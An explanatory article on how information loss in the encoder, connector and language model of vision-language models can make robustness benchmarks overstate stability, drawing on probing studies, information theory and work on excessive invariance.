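# Information Bottlenecks and the Measured Robustness of Multimodal Models

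## How does an image reach the answer, and what is measured when a model is called robust?

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that takes more than one kind of input, such as images, sound and text. Much of the research concerns vision-language models, which take an image and a question or instruction and reply in text. People call such a model robust when its answers stay correct even if the input is degraded, for example by a dirty lens, heavy file compression or deliberate tampering. Researchers usually measure this by degrading a set of test images and counting the answers that remain correct. This count is easy to produce, but interpreting it requires knowing how the image passes through the model.

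A model is shown a photograph of a fruit bowl and asked, "What colour are the bananas?" It answers "yellow", and gives the same answer after heavy speckle is added to the photograph. The model may have recovered the colour despite the speckle. Or the speckle may never have reached the part of the model that answers, or may have made no difference there. An early stage may have smoothed it away, or "yellow" may be the model's language prior, the answer it would favour from the question alone. Stability that comes from not using the input is insensitivity. A photograph of green bananas would reveal it, but the standard robustness test contains only a speckled copy of the yellow ones.

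Smoothing has more mixed effects. A stage that removes speckle and keeps the yellow works as intended. If it also removes the small print on the fruit sticker, the model still answers the question about colour correctly but can no longer name the brand.

### From the photograph to the answer

LLaVA-1.5, an open model with a simple layout that researchers still use as a test bed, first scales each image to 336 × 336 pixels. This leaves a twelve-megapixel photograph with less than a hundredth of its original pixel count. If the scaling averages neighbouring pixels, each new pixel is the mean of about a hundred old ones, and random pixel-to-pixel noise shrinks roughly tenfold. The effect is weaker for smaller originals. Scaling can therefore remove part of a disturbance before any neural network runs.

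The image next goes to the vision encoder, a network that turns it into a grid of feature vectors (lists of numbers). LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. CLIP cuts the picture into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, and *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) gives the resulting grid as 24 × 24, or 576 patches. Each patch becomes a vector, and a stack of transformer layers then updates every vector with information from the others. The output is 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. Their content reflects what CLIP's training rewarded, and captions mention objects such as bananas far more often than visual details such as film grain. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) describes encoders of this type as emphasising high-level meaning while discarding texture, local geometry and fine spatial structure.

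The language model in LLaVA-1.5 works with word vectors of 4,096 numbers, so it cannot take CLIP's output directly. A connector, which some papers call a projector, maps the encoder's features into the language model's input space. In LLaVA-1.5 the connector is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that multiplies each vector by a table of learned weights, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies again. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes the first LLaVA, which used a single multiplication. Developers train the connector first. In the LLaVA recipe that *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes, they freeze the encoder and the language model and adjust only the connector until the language model can reproduce the captions of the training images. The connector therefore first learns to pass on whatever helps with captions.

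The 576 converted vectors are the visual tokens. The language model receives each of them as if it were a word. The software places them in one row with the vectors for the words of the question, and the language model processes the row and produces the answer piece by piece. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole path as one formula:

VLM(x, σ) = LM( FLAT( CONN( ψ(x) ), φ(σ) ) )

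Here x is the image, σ is the text, ψ is the vision encoder, CONN is the connector, φ turns words into vectors, FLAT joins the two sequences, and LM is the language model. In a model of this form, the image can influence the answer only through CONN(ψ(x)). If two photographs yield identical visual tokens, the language model cannot distinguish them, however different they look to a person. The text takes a separate and much shorter route through φ. A bottleneck is any stage on either route that passes on less information about the input than it receives, or less than the next stage can use.

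### Connectors that keep the token count and connectors that cut it

Every visual token adds computation in the language model, and the number of tokens grows with the area of the image. Many designers therefore have the connector shorten the sequence as well as translate it. Li and colleagues compare three open models whose encoders each output 576 vectors. The last column below gives the products of their figures.

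| Model | Connector | Vectors in | Visual tokens out | Numbers per image, in and out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | MLP | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | 589,824 → 2,359,296 |
| Idefics2 | Resampler | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | 663,552 → 262,144 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Patch merger | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | 737,280 → 516,096 |

LLaVA's connector processes each patch separately and outputs one vector per patch. Its output is four times as large as its input, but the longer vectors contain no information about the picture that the shorter ones lacked.

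A resampler has a fixed set of learned query vectors. Each query gathers a weighted mixture of all the patch vectors into one visual token, so the number of tokens does not depend on the size of the image. *Flamingo* (2022) introduced this design to vision-language models, with a resampler that produces 64 outputs. Hugging Face's Idefics2 also uses 64 queries. The number of patch vectors it takes in varies with the image; *What matters when building vision-language models?* (Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues, 2024), which presents the model, reports a reduction from 729 to 64. The Q-Former is a closely related design, a small transformer built around learned queries. It can also take in the text of the instruction, as formalised in *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), so the visual information it passes on may depend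 on the question.

The patch merger in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL is more local. According to Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the software resizes an image's height and width to multiples of 28 pixels, so that the 14-pixel patches always form complete two-by-two blocks. The merger concatenates the four vectors in each block and passes the result through a two-layer MLP. Concatenation loses no information, but the MLP then reduces the 4 × 1,280 = 5,120 numbers to a token of 3,584.

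The merger also keeps explicit information about the image's layout that the resampler loses. Fang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLaVA-UHD v4*, note that merging preserves a coarse version of the image grid because each token still corresponds to one small square, whereas a resampler's queries attend to the whole image and lose explicit spatial correspondence. With a resampler, any positional information the language model needs has to be learned in training.

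Researchers disagree about which connectors count as compressed. Li and colleagues call both the patch merger and the resampler "feature-compressing" because they output fewer tokens than they take in. Zhang and colleagues use "compressed" only for connectors with a small, fixed number of output tokens. They call a connector "uncompressed" if its output is proportional to its input, even if it returns only a half or a quarter as many tokens, so Qwen2.5-VL's merger is uncompressed by their definition. Anyone comparing results on "compressed" models needs to check which definition each paper uses.

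Newer models mostly keep the merging design and change the ratio. In Qwen3-VL, one visual token covers 32 × 32 pixels, according to *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash merges three-by-three blocks, which cuts the token count ninefold (DeepSeek, 2026). Gemma 4 caps the number of tokens instead. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists five settings from 70 to 1,120 tokens, so the limit for the same photograph can vary sixteenfold. Some systems also drop tokens while the model is running, a technique called token compression that is separate from the connector.

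A few models depart from the formula. Flamingo feeds image features into the language model at several depths through extra attention layers, instead of placing them in the row of words. Qwen3-VL does both. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the usual encoder, merger and language model, plus a side channel that adds features from three levels of the encoder inside the first three layers of the language model. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no vision encoder. It converts each patch of 48 × 48 pixels with one large matrix multiplication, so the language model does nearly all the work of interpreting the picture. Outsiders do not know the layout of most closed commercial models.

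### Ways to disturb an input

A perturbation is any change made to an input to test a model. Two kinds dominate the literature, and the resulting score should be interpreted differently for each.

A corruption is a perturbation that is not designed to fool the model, such as noise, blur or snow. ImageNet-C, a 2019 collection of artificially damaged photographs, made corruptions a standard test for image classifiers, and work on vision-language models has extended it. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applies 49 types of corruption. It applies 42 of them, including fog, JPEG compression, rotation, covered regions and overlaid text, at low, medium and high severity. The other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, have no severity levels. This gives 133 damaged versions of each test set, all with the original wording of the questions. *Benchmarking Robustness of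 Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023) also corrupts the text, for example by misspelling words or deleting nouns.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to make the model fail. It is typically too slight for a person to notice, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) includes this condition in its description of such attacks. Testers enforce the condition with a budget, usually written ε. A budget of 8/255, which Zhang and colleagues use in one of their attacks, means that no colour value in the image may change by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) uses a common format, reporting accuracy on clean images beside accuracy at budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255.

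A corruption score estimates how well the model performs on images damaged by that corruption. An attack score is meant to measure performance under the worst change within the budget, but no practical attack is guaranteed to find that change. Accuracy after an attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

### What the scores count

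Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that the model answers correctly, and robust accuracy is the same share for perturbed inputs. Saxena and colleagues report the accuracy drop, which is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, in percentage points. Chen and colleagues use relative robustness, which equals robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly on clean photographs and 144 on speckled ones. Its clean accuracy is 80% and its robust accuracy is 72%. The accuracy drop is 8 percentage points, and the relative robustness is 72/80 = 0.90.

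A weaker model whose score falls from 50% to 45% has the same relative robustness, 0.90, and a smaller drop, 5 points, although it gets far fewer speckled photographs right. A model that ignores pictures entirely might score 40% by guessing well from the wording of the questions. Speckle would not change its score, so its drop would be zero and its relative robustness 1.00, better than the other two models on both measures. Chen and colleagues guard against the most obvious cases by striking out, in their main results, high values of relative robustness that go with quite low performance. This helps when the clean score is visibly poor, but not when a benchmark contains many questions that a model can answer by guessing, because then the clean score looks respectable too.

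Another limitation of these measures is that they use only the final answer. In Saxena and colleagues' procedure, a small program extracts the chosen option from the model's reply and marks it right or wrong. If speckle lowers the probability of "yellow" from 0.99 to 0.51 and the model still chooses "yellow", the score doesn't change. Totals also hide changes in individual answers. The first model's net loss of 16 questions could mean that 16 answers went from right to wrong, or that 30 did and 14 others became right by luck.

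A correct answer also doesn't show which part of the model was responsible for it. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* for models like Qwen3-VL, where visual features enter the language model at more than one depth. Standard tests send the same picture to every entry point. When the answer is correct, one entry point may have carried all the evidence, or each may have carried enough alone, and accuracy is the same either way. The fruit bowl example is ambiguous in the same way, because the answer could have come from the image or from the wording of the question.

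To learn what happened before the answer, researchers have to examine the model's internal features, and the simplest tool for this is the linear probe. A researcher freezes the model, records its features at one stage for many images, and trains a simple classifier, which computes a weighted sum of those features, to predict some property such as the colour of the fruit. If the classifier succeeds on images it was not trained on, the features at that stage contain the property in a form that a simple classifier can extract. A failure is harder to interpret, because the property may still be present in a form the classifier cannot use.

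## Why can losing information make a model's score look stable?

A perturbation can change an answer only by changing something that the answering part of the model receives. For the speckled fruit bowl, the path forms a chain:

perturbation → image X → representation Z → answer

Z is the output of the bottleneck under study, for instance the 64 visual tokens of Idefics2. The question Q reaches the language model separately, and Y is the correct answer. In a model with side channels, such as Qwen3-VL, Z must also include what the side channels carry.

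Mutual information, written I(Y; Z), is the average number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero when the two are unrelated. The data processing inequality concerns a chain Y → X → Z, in which Z depends on Y only through X. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, state it for the case where Y is the class of an image and Z is the output of some processing step:

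I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; Z)

Processing a photograph can't add information about the fruit that the photograph lacked. Sharpening software may make a sticker easier to read, but if the brand can no longer be determined from the original pixels, it can't be determined from the sharpened copy either.

The inequality applies to the disturbance too. Let S record whether the tester added speckle. For a given question, S → X → Z → answer is also a chain, so the answer contains no more information about S than Z does, and Z contains no more than the image X. Each stage can lose information about both the speckle and the colour, and the inequality doesn't guarantee that information about the speckle is lost faster. An encoder that removes the speckle produces a steady answer whether it keeps the colour or removes it too.

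### A limit on how far accuracy can move

How much a score can change depends on how much the clean and perturbed test sets still differ after the bottleneck. Total variation distance (TV) measures this difference as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

Let P be the joint distribution of the correct answer, the question and the representation (Y, Q, Z) on clean images, and P′ the same distribution on perturbed images. The model computes its answer from Q and Z. "The answer is correct" is therefore an event C that depends only on Y, Q and Z. Clean accuracy is P(C) and robust accuracy is P′(C). Since TV is the largest gap over all events, the gap for this one event can't exceed it:

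|P(C) − P′(C)| ≤ TV(P, P′)

If the distance is 0.03, accuracy changes by at most 3 percentage points, whichever language model reads the tokens. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, derives a similar limit for raw inputs, but with an extra factor of 2. The factor is unnecessary because probabilities add up to one. Whatever P′ gains on some cases it loses on others, so the probability of any single event can change by at most half the combined gains and losses.

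A small total variation distance (TV) guarantees a stable score, but a large one doesn't imply a drop. Suppose a linear probe on the visual tokens can tell clean photographs from speckled ones 95% of the time, with equal numbers of each. No classifier can be right more than (1 + TV)/2 of the time, so TV is at least 0.90. Accuracy might then change by 90 points, or it might not change at all, because the speckle may affect only token features that make no difference to the model's answer about colour.

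A perturbation's effect on accuracy depends on where it moves the cases. *When to Trust a PFN* gives an exact formula, in which the accuracy drop equals the extra probability that the shifted data place on cases the model gets wrong. A perturbation that moves 10% of cases, a distance of 0.10, lowers accuracy by 10 points if they all go from right to wrong and raises it by 10 points if they all go from wrong to right. If the model was already wrong on them and stays wrong, accuracy doesn't change.

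*Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) derives a multimodal limit of this kind. The limit grows with the divergence between the familiar and shifted images, the divergence between the two sets of questions, and the mismatch between the model's answers and the reference answers. The paper tests it on four LLaVA models under 34 synthetic shifts, built from blur, frost, typing errors and replaced words, and 27 natural shifts, built from less familiar images and translated questions. The estimated limit correlated with the estimated performance gap at 0.75 across the synthetic shifts and 0.57 across the natural ones. Larger shifts in the input therefore tend to reduce performance more, though with a good deal of scatter.

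Their measure of performance also illustrates the problem with comparing a model to itself. It is the mutual information between the query and the model's response, minus the mutual information between the query and the reference response. If a model ignores its input, the first term is zero, so it scores poorly on every dataset. But the difference between its scores on two datasets then depends only on the reference responses, and is zero if they are equally informative about the query in both.

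### A representation that never changes

In the extreme case, the bottleneck outputs the same Z for every picture. The perturbation doesn't change the questions or correct answers, so P and P′ are identical and the distance between them is zero. Like the model that ignores pictures, this one has no visual skill, and it keeps its score under any corruption or attack on the image, however strong. The best it can do is give each question its most common answer.

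A shift in the data can also make a working model give the same prediction for every input. *When to Trust a PFN* gives an idealised argument that this happens when inputs are very far from the model's reference data, because they all produce nearly the same internal features. Accuracy then equals the frequency of the predicted label in the new data, so it can fall sharply or even rise. In the paper's example from an income dataset, always predicting "low income" is more accurate for women than the model's usual predictions, because fewer of the women had high incomes. The argument assumes a single attention layer and data with almost no overlap, so it describes a limiting case. Still, the income example suggests that a stable score doesn't necessarily mean the model has kept its skill.

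Most bottlenecks lose only part of the information, and Fano's inequality turns a partial loss into a ceiling on accuracy. Let e be the error rate, K the number of possible answers, and H(Y | Q, Z) the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the correct answer once the question and Z are known. Then

H(Y | Q, Z) ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(K − 1)

where h(e) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability e. For a question with four equally likely options and no hint in the wording, the initial uncertainty is 2 bits. If Z supplies one bit, solving the inequality gives a maximum accuracy of about 81%. With half a bit the maximum is about 65%, and with none it is 25%, the rate of blind guessing. These ceilings are generous. A bit that narrows four colours down to two leaves a best guess that is right only half the time.

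The ceiling limits a model's accuracy before any perturbation, so it also limits how far that accuracy can fall. A model with full information can drop 75 points, from 100% to the guessing rate of 25%. A model with half a bit starts at 65% at most, so it can fall by at most 40 points before it is guessing too. Its drop is smaller because it never had some of the information that the first model loses during the test. A perturbation that actively misleads a model can push it below the guessing rate.

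### Two models on one benchmark

Real benchmarks mix questions that a model answers from the image with questions that it answers from its language prior. Let u be the share answered from the image. Suppose these answers are right 95% of the time on clean images and 75% on corrupted ones, and the prior is right 60% of the time on both. Then:

clean accuracy = 0.95u + 0.60(1 − u)

robust accuracy = 0.75u + 0.60(1 − u)

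| Share answered from the image (u) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy drop | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 95% | 75% | 20 points | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 77.5% | 67.5% | 10 points | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 67% | 63% | 4 points | 0.94 |
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 1.00 |

The model that always uses the image is more accurate than the model with u = 0.2, by 28 points on clean images and 12 points on corrupted ones. But its accuracy drop is five times as large and its relative robustness is lower, so a leaderboard sorted by either measure would rank the less accurate model first.

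The models' vision is identical in this example. When either model uses the image, corruption cuts its accuracy from 95% to 75%, so its overall accuracy drop is 20 points multiplied by u, the fraction of images it uses. A benchmark that reports only the overall drop can't separate these two factors. A drop of 4 points could come from a model that uses every image and loses 4 points, or from one that uses a fifth of the images and loses 20 points on those.

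In this example, subtracting the accuracy of the prior alone removes the illusion of stability. The model with u = 1 scores 35 points above the prior on clean images and 15 points above it on corrupted ones, so it keeps 43% of its advantage. The model with u = 0.2 scores 7 and 3 points above the prior, so it also keeps 43%. The correction is exact only because the example gives the prior the same accuracy on every question. On a real benchmark, the questions that a model answers from the image may well be the hardest to guess.

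A bottleneck lowers u by removing information that some questions need. If the encoder discards small print, the language model has to guess every brand name, and further damage to the print doesn't change those guesses. Usually the loss lowers the clean score, as in the table. But if the prior were right 90% of the time, the model with u = 0.2 would score 91% on clean images and 87% on corrupted ones. It would then beat the model that always uses the image, which scores 75% on corrupted images, so even robust accuracy would favour the wrong model. That ranking would be accurate for the benchmark but a poor guide to performance where the prior is often wrong, such as in a shop that sells green bananas.

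### Information that is present but unreadable

So far, "losing" information has meant that Z no longer contains it. In Shannon's theory, which defines mutual information, that is the only way to lose it. An invertible operation, one that can be undone exactly, loses no information. Shuffling the pixels of the banana photograph by a fixed secret rule is invertible, so the shuffled picture has the same mutual information with the fruit's colour and the brand on the sticker as the original. A person might still be able to tell the colour from the shuffled picture, but could not read the brand.

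Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a similar case. An encrypted message has as much Shannon information about its subject as the plain text, since unlimited computation could decode it, but an ordinary reader learns almost nothing from it. Their remedy is to define information relative to a reader. They first choose a family V of predictors, for example all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty about Y given Z, written H_V(Y | Z), is the lowest average value of −log f[Z](Y) that any predictor f in the family can reach, where f[Z](Y) is the probability that f gives to the correct label. The uncertainty without any input, H_V(Y | ∅), has the same definition for predictors that receive nothing. Usable information is the difference:

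I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z)

Xu and colleagues require the family V to include the option of ignoring the input, so the difference can't be negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. A smaller family leaves at least as much uncertainty.

An example with two features shows how usable information differs from Shannon information. Each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other, and the bananas are yellow when the signs agree and green when they differ. Together the features determine the colour, so they contain one bit of Shannon information about it. A linear classifier can extract none of it, because neither feature alone is related to the colour, and adding them in any proportion doesn't help. If a later layer multiplies the features, the product is +1 for yellow and −1 for green, so a linear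 classifier can predict the colour perfectly. The information usable by a linear classifier has risen from zero to one bit, while the Shannon information has stayed the same.

Processing can therefore increase usable information, although the data processing inequality rules this out for Shannon information. A vision encoder depends on this increase, because the pixels already contain everything it can output about the fruit, and its job is to make some of that easy to read. Processing can also make information harder to read without destroying it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation encoding the label in a strongly nonlinear form can have high total information but little that a linear reader can use.

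In a vision-language model, the connector passes visual tokens to the language model. If the language model can't extract the brand from those tokens, it falls back on its prior, and its score on brand questions is as stable as if the tokens had lost the brand altogether. The two problems need different fixes, because a better-trained language model could recover the brand only if the tokens still contain it, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether they do.

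Usable information is also much easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to measure in high dimensions, such as those of LLaVA's visual tokens. For a restricted family of predictors, Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the estimation error, which typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. A linear probe estimates the information usable by linear classifiers, though the language model may be able to extract more or less than the probe does.

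### Ignoring noise and ignoring the object

Information loss is not bad in itself. A model has to discard most of the information in a photograph to reply "yellow". Turgeman and Tirer proved that this kind of loss can improve accuracy. The data processing inequality implies that the best possible classifier never gains from processing its input, but real classifiers learn from limited data, and irrelevant variation makes learning harder.

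Turgeman and Tirer analyse two classes of points in d dimensions, scattered around opposite centres. The classifier estimates each centre from N training examples and assigns a new point to the nearer estimate. The processing step reduces d dimensions to k while preserving the direction that separates the classes. They show that when each class has the same number of examples, this step lowers the (approximate) error rate for every finite N. For centres two standard deviations from their midpoint, with ten examples per class and 1,000 dimensions, their formula gives an error of about 30%. Reducing the dimensions to 100 lowers the error to about 10%, compared with 2.3% for a classifier that knows the true centres. The benefit depends entirely on which directions are removed, because without the separating direction the classifier could only guess. The information bottleneck is a training objective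 that also aims to discard information selectively, by penalising what a representation retains about its input beyond what it needs for the label.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) define the distinction in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* by comparing the model with an oracle, such as a person who labels the image. A change to the image is a nuisance if the oracle's label stays the same, as with speckle on yellow bananas. It is semantic if the label changes, as when someone recolours the bananas green. Designers want a model to be invariant to nuisance changes, but invariance to semantic changes is excessive. When an image exploits excessive invariance, the correct label changes but the model's prediction does not.

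To find such images, they built an image classifier that can run backwards. Its last layer outputs as many numbers as the image contains, but the decision uses only 1,000 of them, one score for each category in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers combined the 1,000 scores from one photograph with the unused numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second photograph but had exactly the scores of the first. They report that they could combine practically any content with any set of scores in this way. The classifier's error on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 29.5%, between those of two standard networks of the time, so it was not unusually poor. An approximate version of the procedure also worked on a conventional network, ResNet-152.

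The same design allowed a test of whether the ignored numbers were irrelevant. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, the network's own scores gave an error of 0.39%, while a new classifier that received only the ignored numbers had an error of 0.34%. The ignored numbers also contained enough information to identify the digit, but the network didn't use it. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the usual training objective, which rewards a correct label but gives no further reward for using all the evidence.

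The researchers then modified MNIST so that the position of a single added pixel gave away the digit. A standard network made no errors with the pixel present but misclassified 73.8% of the digits once it was removed, although they were as legible as before. The network would probably have looked stable in a robustness test that smudged the digits but left the pixel in place. In another version, a background texture matched the digit during training, and the error reached 87.8% when the researchers paired textures and digits at random. A revised objective, which penalised label information in the ignored numbers, reduced the reversible network's error without the pixel to 34.7%, from 57.1% with the usual objective.

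Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, asked whether defences against attacks make excessive invariance worse. They altered MNIST digits just enough that people would see different digits, while staying within the budgets that defences are meant to withstand. Forty people labelled the results. With a budget of 0.3, or 30% of the range from black to white, the automatic procedure changed people's labels for 21 of 100 images. The table compares the models' accuracy under a conventional attack at this budget with how often they agreed with people on the images whose label had changed. ABS and Binary-ABS are defences that classify a digit by how well learned models of each digit can reproduce it. Adversarial training means training on attacked images.

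| Model | Accuracy under a conventional attack | Agreement with people on changed digits |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained | 92% | 0% |

The order reverses completely. Each percentage is rough because so few images were changed, but the pattern recurred with other budgets and other ways of measuring the change. When the researchers trained a series of models against increasingly large perturbations, the models agreed with people less as their conventional robustness rose. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) likewise reports that classifiers trained for this kind of robustness were more vulnerable to such images than undefended ones.

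A defence can be proven stable and still mislabel altered images. One defence was proven to give the original label for at least 87% of test images, whatever an attacker does within a budget of 0.4. On 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with human judges only 63% of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with them only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, and for many of these images the prediction should have changed.

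Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the pixel budget being a poor measure of meaning. In their ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by the same total amount as adding faint random noise. A model that ignores all changes of that size will miss the pineapple. They also prove that constructing a distance measure that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

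The paper explains that a model can ignore the object and still do well on ordinary test data if it relies on a feature that is both hard to disturb and correlated with the label. Suppose the true class depends on a "shape" value of +0.5 or −0.5, and an "ink" value of +1 or −1 nearly always has the same sign in the test data. A classifier that uses only ink is almost always right, and no change smaller than 1 can flip its output. But a change to the shape value of just over 0.5 is enough to flip the true class. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to the digit 8, even under considerable noise. A language prior is also a good predictor of the answer, and damage to the image cannot affect it.

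Both sets of experiments used image classifiers, and most of their numbers come from MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only vision task on which anyone had achieved robustness to large perturbations, and they expected the conflict to appear elsewhere once models became robust enough. They also cite earlier work by Engstrom and colleagues, which found the opposite pattern inside networks. For robust models, it was harder to find two images that looked different to people but had nearly the same features just before the decision. A classifier's final choice can thus stay the same when an image changes, even though its internal features change.

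## What do probes find when the same corruption is measured at each stage?

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes at three points on the path from a vision-language model's vision encoder to its written reply, and compared them with the model's own answers. Corrupting the photographs usually lowered the accuracy of the answers by fewer percentage points than it lowered the accuracy of the probe on the encoder. The researchers suspect that the later stages pass on visual information poorly, so they don't pass on the effects of the corruption either. This is the insensitivity described above, observed in real models, but the evidence is clear in only one of the four models they tested on corrupted photographs.

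### Three probes and a written answer

The first probe takes the vision encoder's output, the second takes the connector's output, and the third, called the output probe, takes the language model's final features. Four of the seven models in the study have all three stages. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use a Q-Former as their connector, while LLaVA-1.5 and its successor LLaVA-NEXT use an MLP. The other three, CLIP, CoCa and ALBEF, have no language model that writes answers.

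Each stage outputs many vectors per image, but the probe takes only one, so Chandhok and colleagues average them. In LLaVA-1.5 this average pooling turns the encoder's 576 vectors into one vector of 1,024 numbers. Every patch counts equally, so a brand sticker that fills one patch contributes 1/576 of the result. Averaging also discards which patch a feature came from, unless the encoder has already stored the position in the vector.

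The researchers train the probe to identify the correct option from the pooled vectors of the training images, then score it on separate test images. To get the written answer, they ask the model a question such as "What is the central object in the image?" and list the choices. A program then matches the reply to a choice, ignoring differences in punctuation and phrasing. Only the probe is trained on this exact task.

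### What a control task rules out

A probe is a learner, so it may succeed through its own effort rather than because the features make the property easy to read. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this while studying how a language model represents parts of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, and a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

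selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes' part-of-speech scores are nearly equal, but the network could have reached its score largely by memorising words.

Chandhok and colleagues used a simpler control, randomly shuffling the correct labels among the images, and report the results for LLaVA-NEXT. On 15 kinds of everyday object, where guessing gives about 7%, the three probes scored between 10% and 16%. On 15 dog breeds they scored between 5% and 6%. Oddly, the output probe scored 9% on a counting task with four options, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

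This control is weaker than the original. Hewitt and Liang's test words also occur in the training text, so a probe can score well by memorising their labels. A shuffled label carries no information about a photograph the probe has never seen, so even a probe with unlimited memory would score near chance. The low scores show that the probes' success on the real task depends on a relation between features and labels, and not merely on some labels being more common, but they don't measure how much the probe could learn by itself. A closer equivalent for photographs would give each brand of fruit a random code and use the same codes in training and testing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task only as random labels assigned to inputs, which doesn't distinguish between these two designs.

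*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the original design because the best solution to such a control is a pure memoriser, which makes the control unlike any real language task. A more recent approach designs each control to test for a specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting an internal state into a language model will succeed. States from early in the chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than probes trained on these shuffled labels, so they had picked up something besides position. Similarly, shuffling object labels only among photographs with similar backgrounds would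 show whether a probe detects a boat or just the water around it.

### Accuracy before any corruption

The table gives Chandhok and colleagues' results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on clean images. The last column shows the accuracy of Vicuna, LLaVA-1.5's language model, when it receives the question without the image.

| Task | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Output probe | Written answer | No image |
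|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Pascal VOC) | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% | 8.7% |
| Dog breeds (Stanford Dogs) | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% | 11.6% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.1% | 34.6% | 7.7% |
| Counting one to four objects (PaintSkills) | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | not reported |
| Left, right, above or below (PaintSkills) | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 25.6% |

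A linear classifier can identify a dog's breed from the visual tokens almost nine times out of ten, but the model names it correctly only one time in five. The output probe does nearly as poorly as the written answers, so at least part of the failure occurs before the model words its answer. InstructBLIP does seem to lose accuracy in wording its answers about everyday objects, where its output probe scores 95.0% and its written answers 70.0%.

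A larger language model narrows the gap on dog breeds but does not close it. In LLaVA-NEXT, going from 7 to 34 billion parameters raises the accuracy of the written answers from 31.0% to 49.4%, while the encoder probe's accuracy stays at about 91%. Chandhok and colleagues attribute the gap to the joint training of the connector and language model. They found that only 0.17% of the 665,000 examples used to fine-tune LLaVA concern dog breeds.

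### The same corruption at four points

The researchers applied seven corruptions to Pascal VOC photographs: four types of noise, two types of blur, and snow. They chose corruptions that affect vision-language models more than most others do. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, and, for comparison, the accuracy of the written answers on clean photographs.

| Model | Clean accuracy, written answer | Drop, encoder probe | Drop, connector probe | Drop, output probe | Drop, written answer |
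|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 38.0% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 (a gain) |
| InstructBLIP | 70.0% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 90.2% | 6.0 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| LLaVA-NEXT | 94.1% | 7.6 | 8.4 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

In every model, the written answers lose less accuracy than the encoder probe. BLIP-2 is by far the least accurate model, yet it would rank as the most robust by the last column alone. Chandhok and colleagues write that the final stage only "appears" robust because visual information and the effects of corruption both transfer poorly to it.

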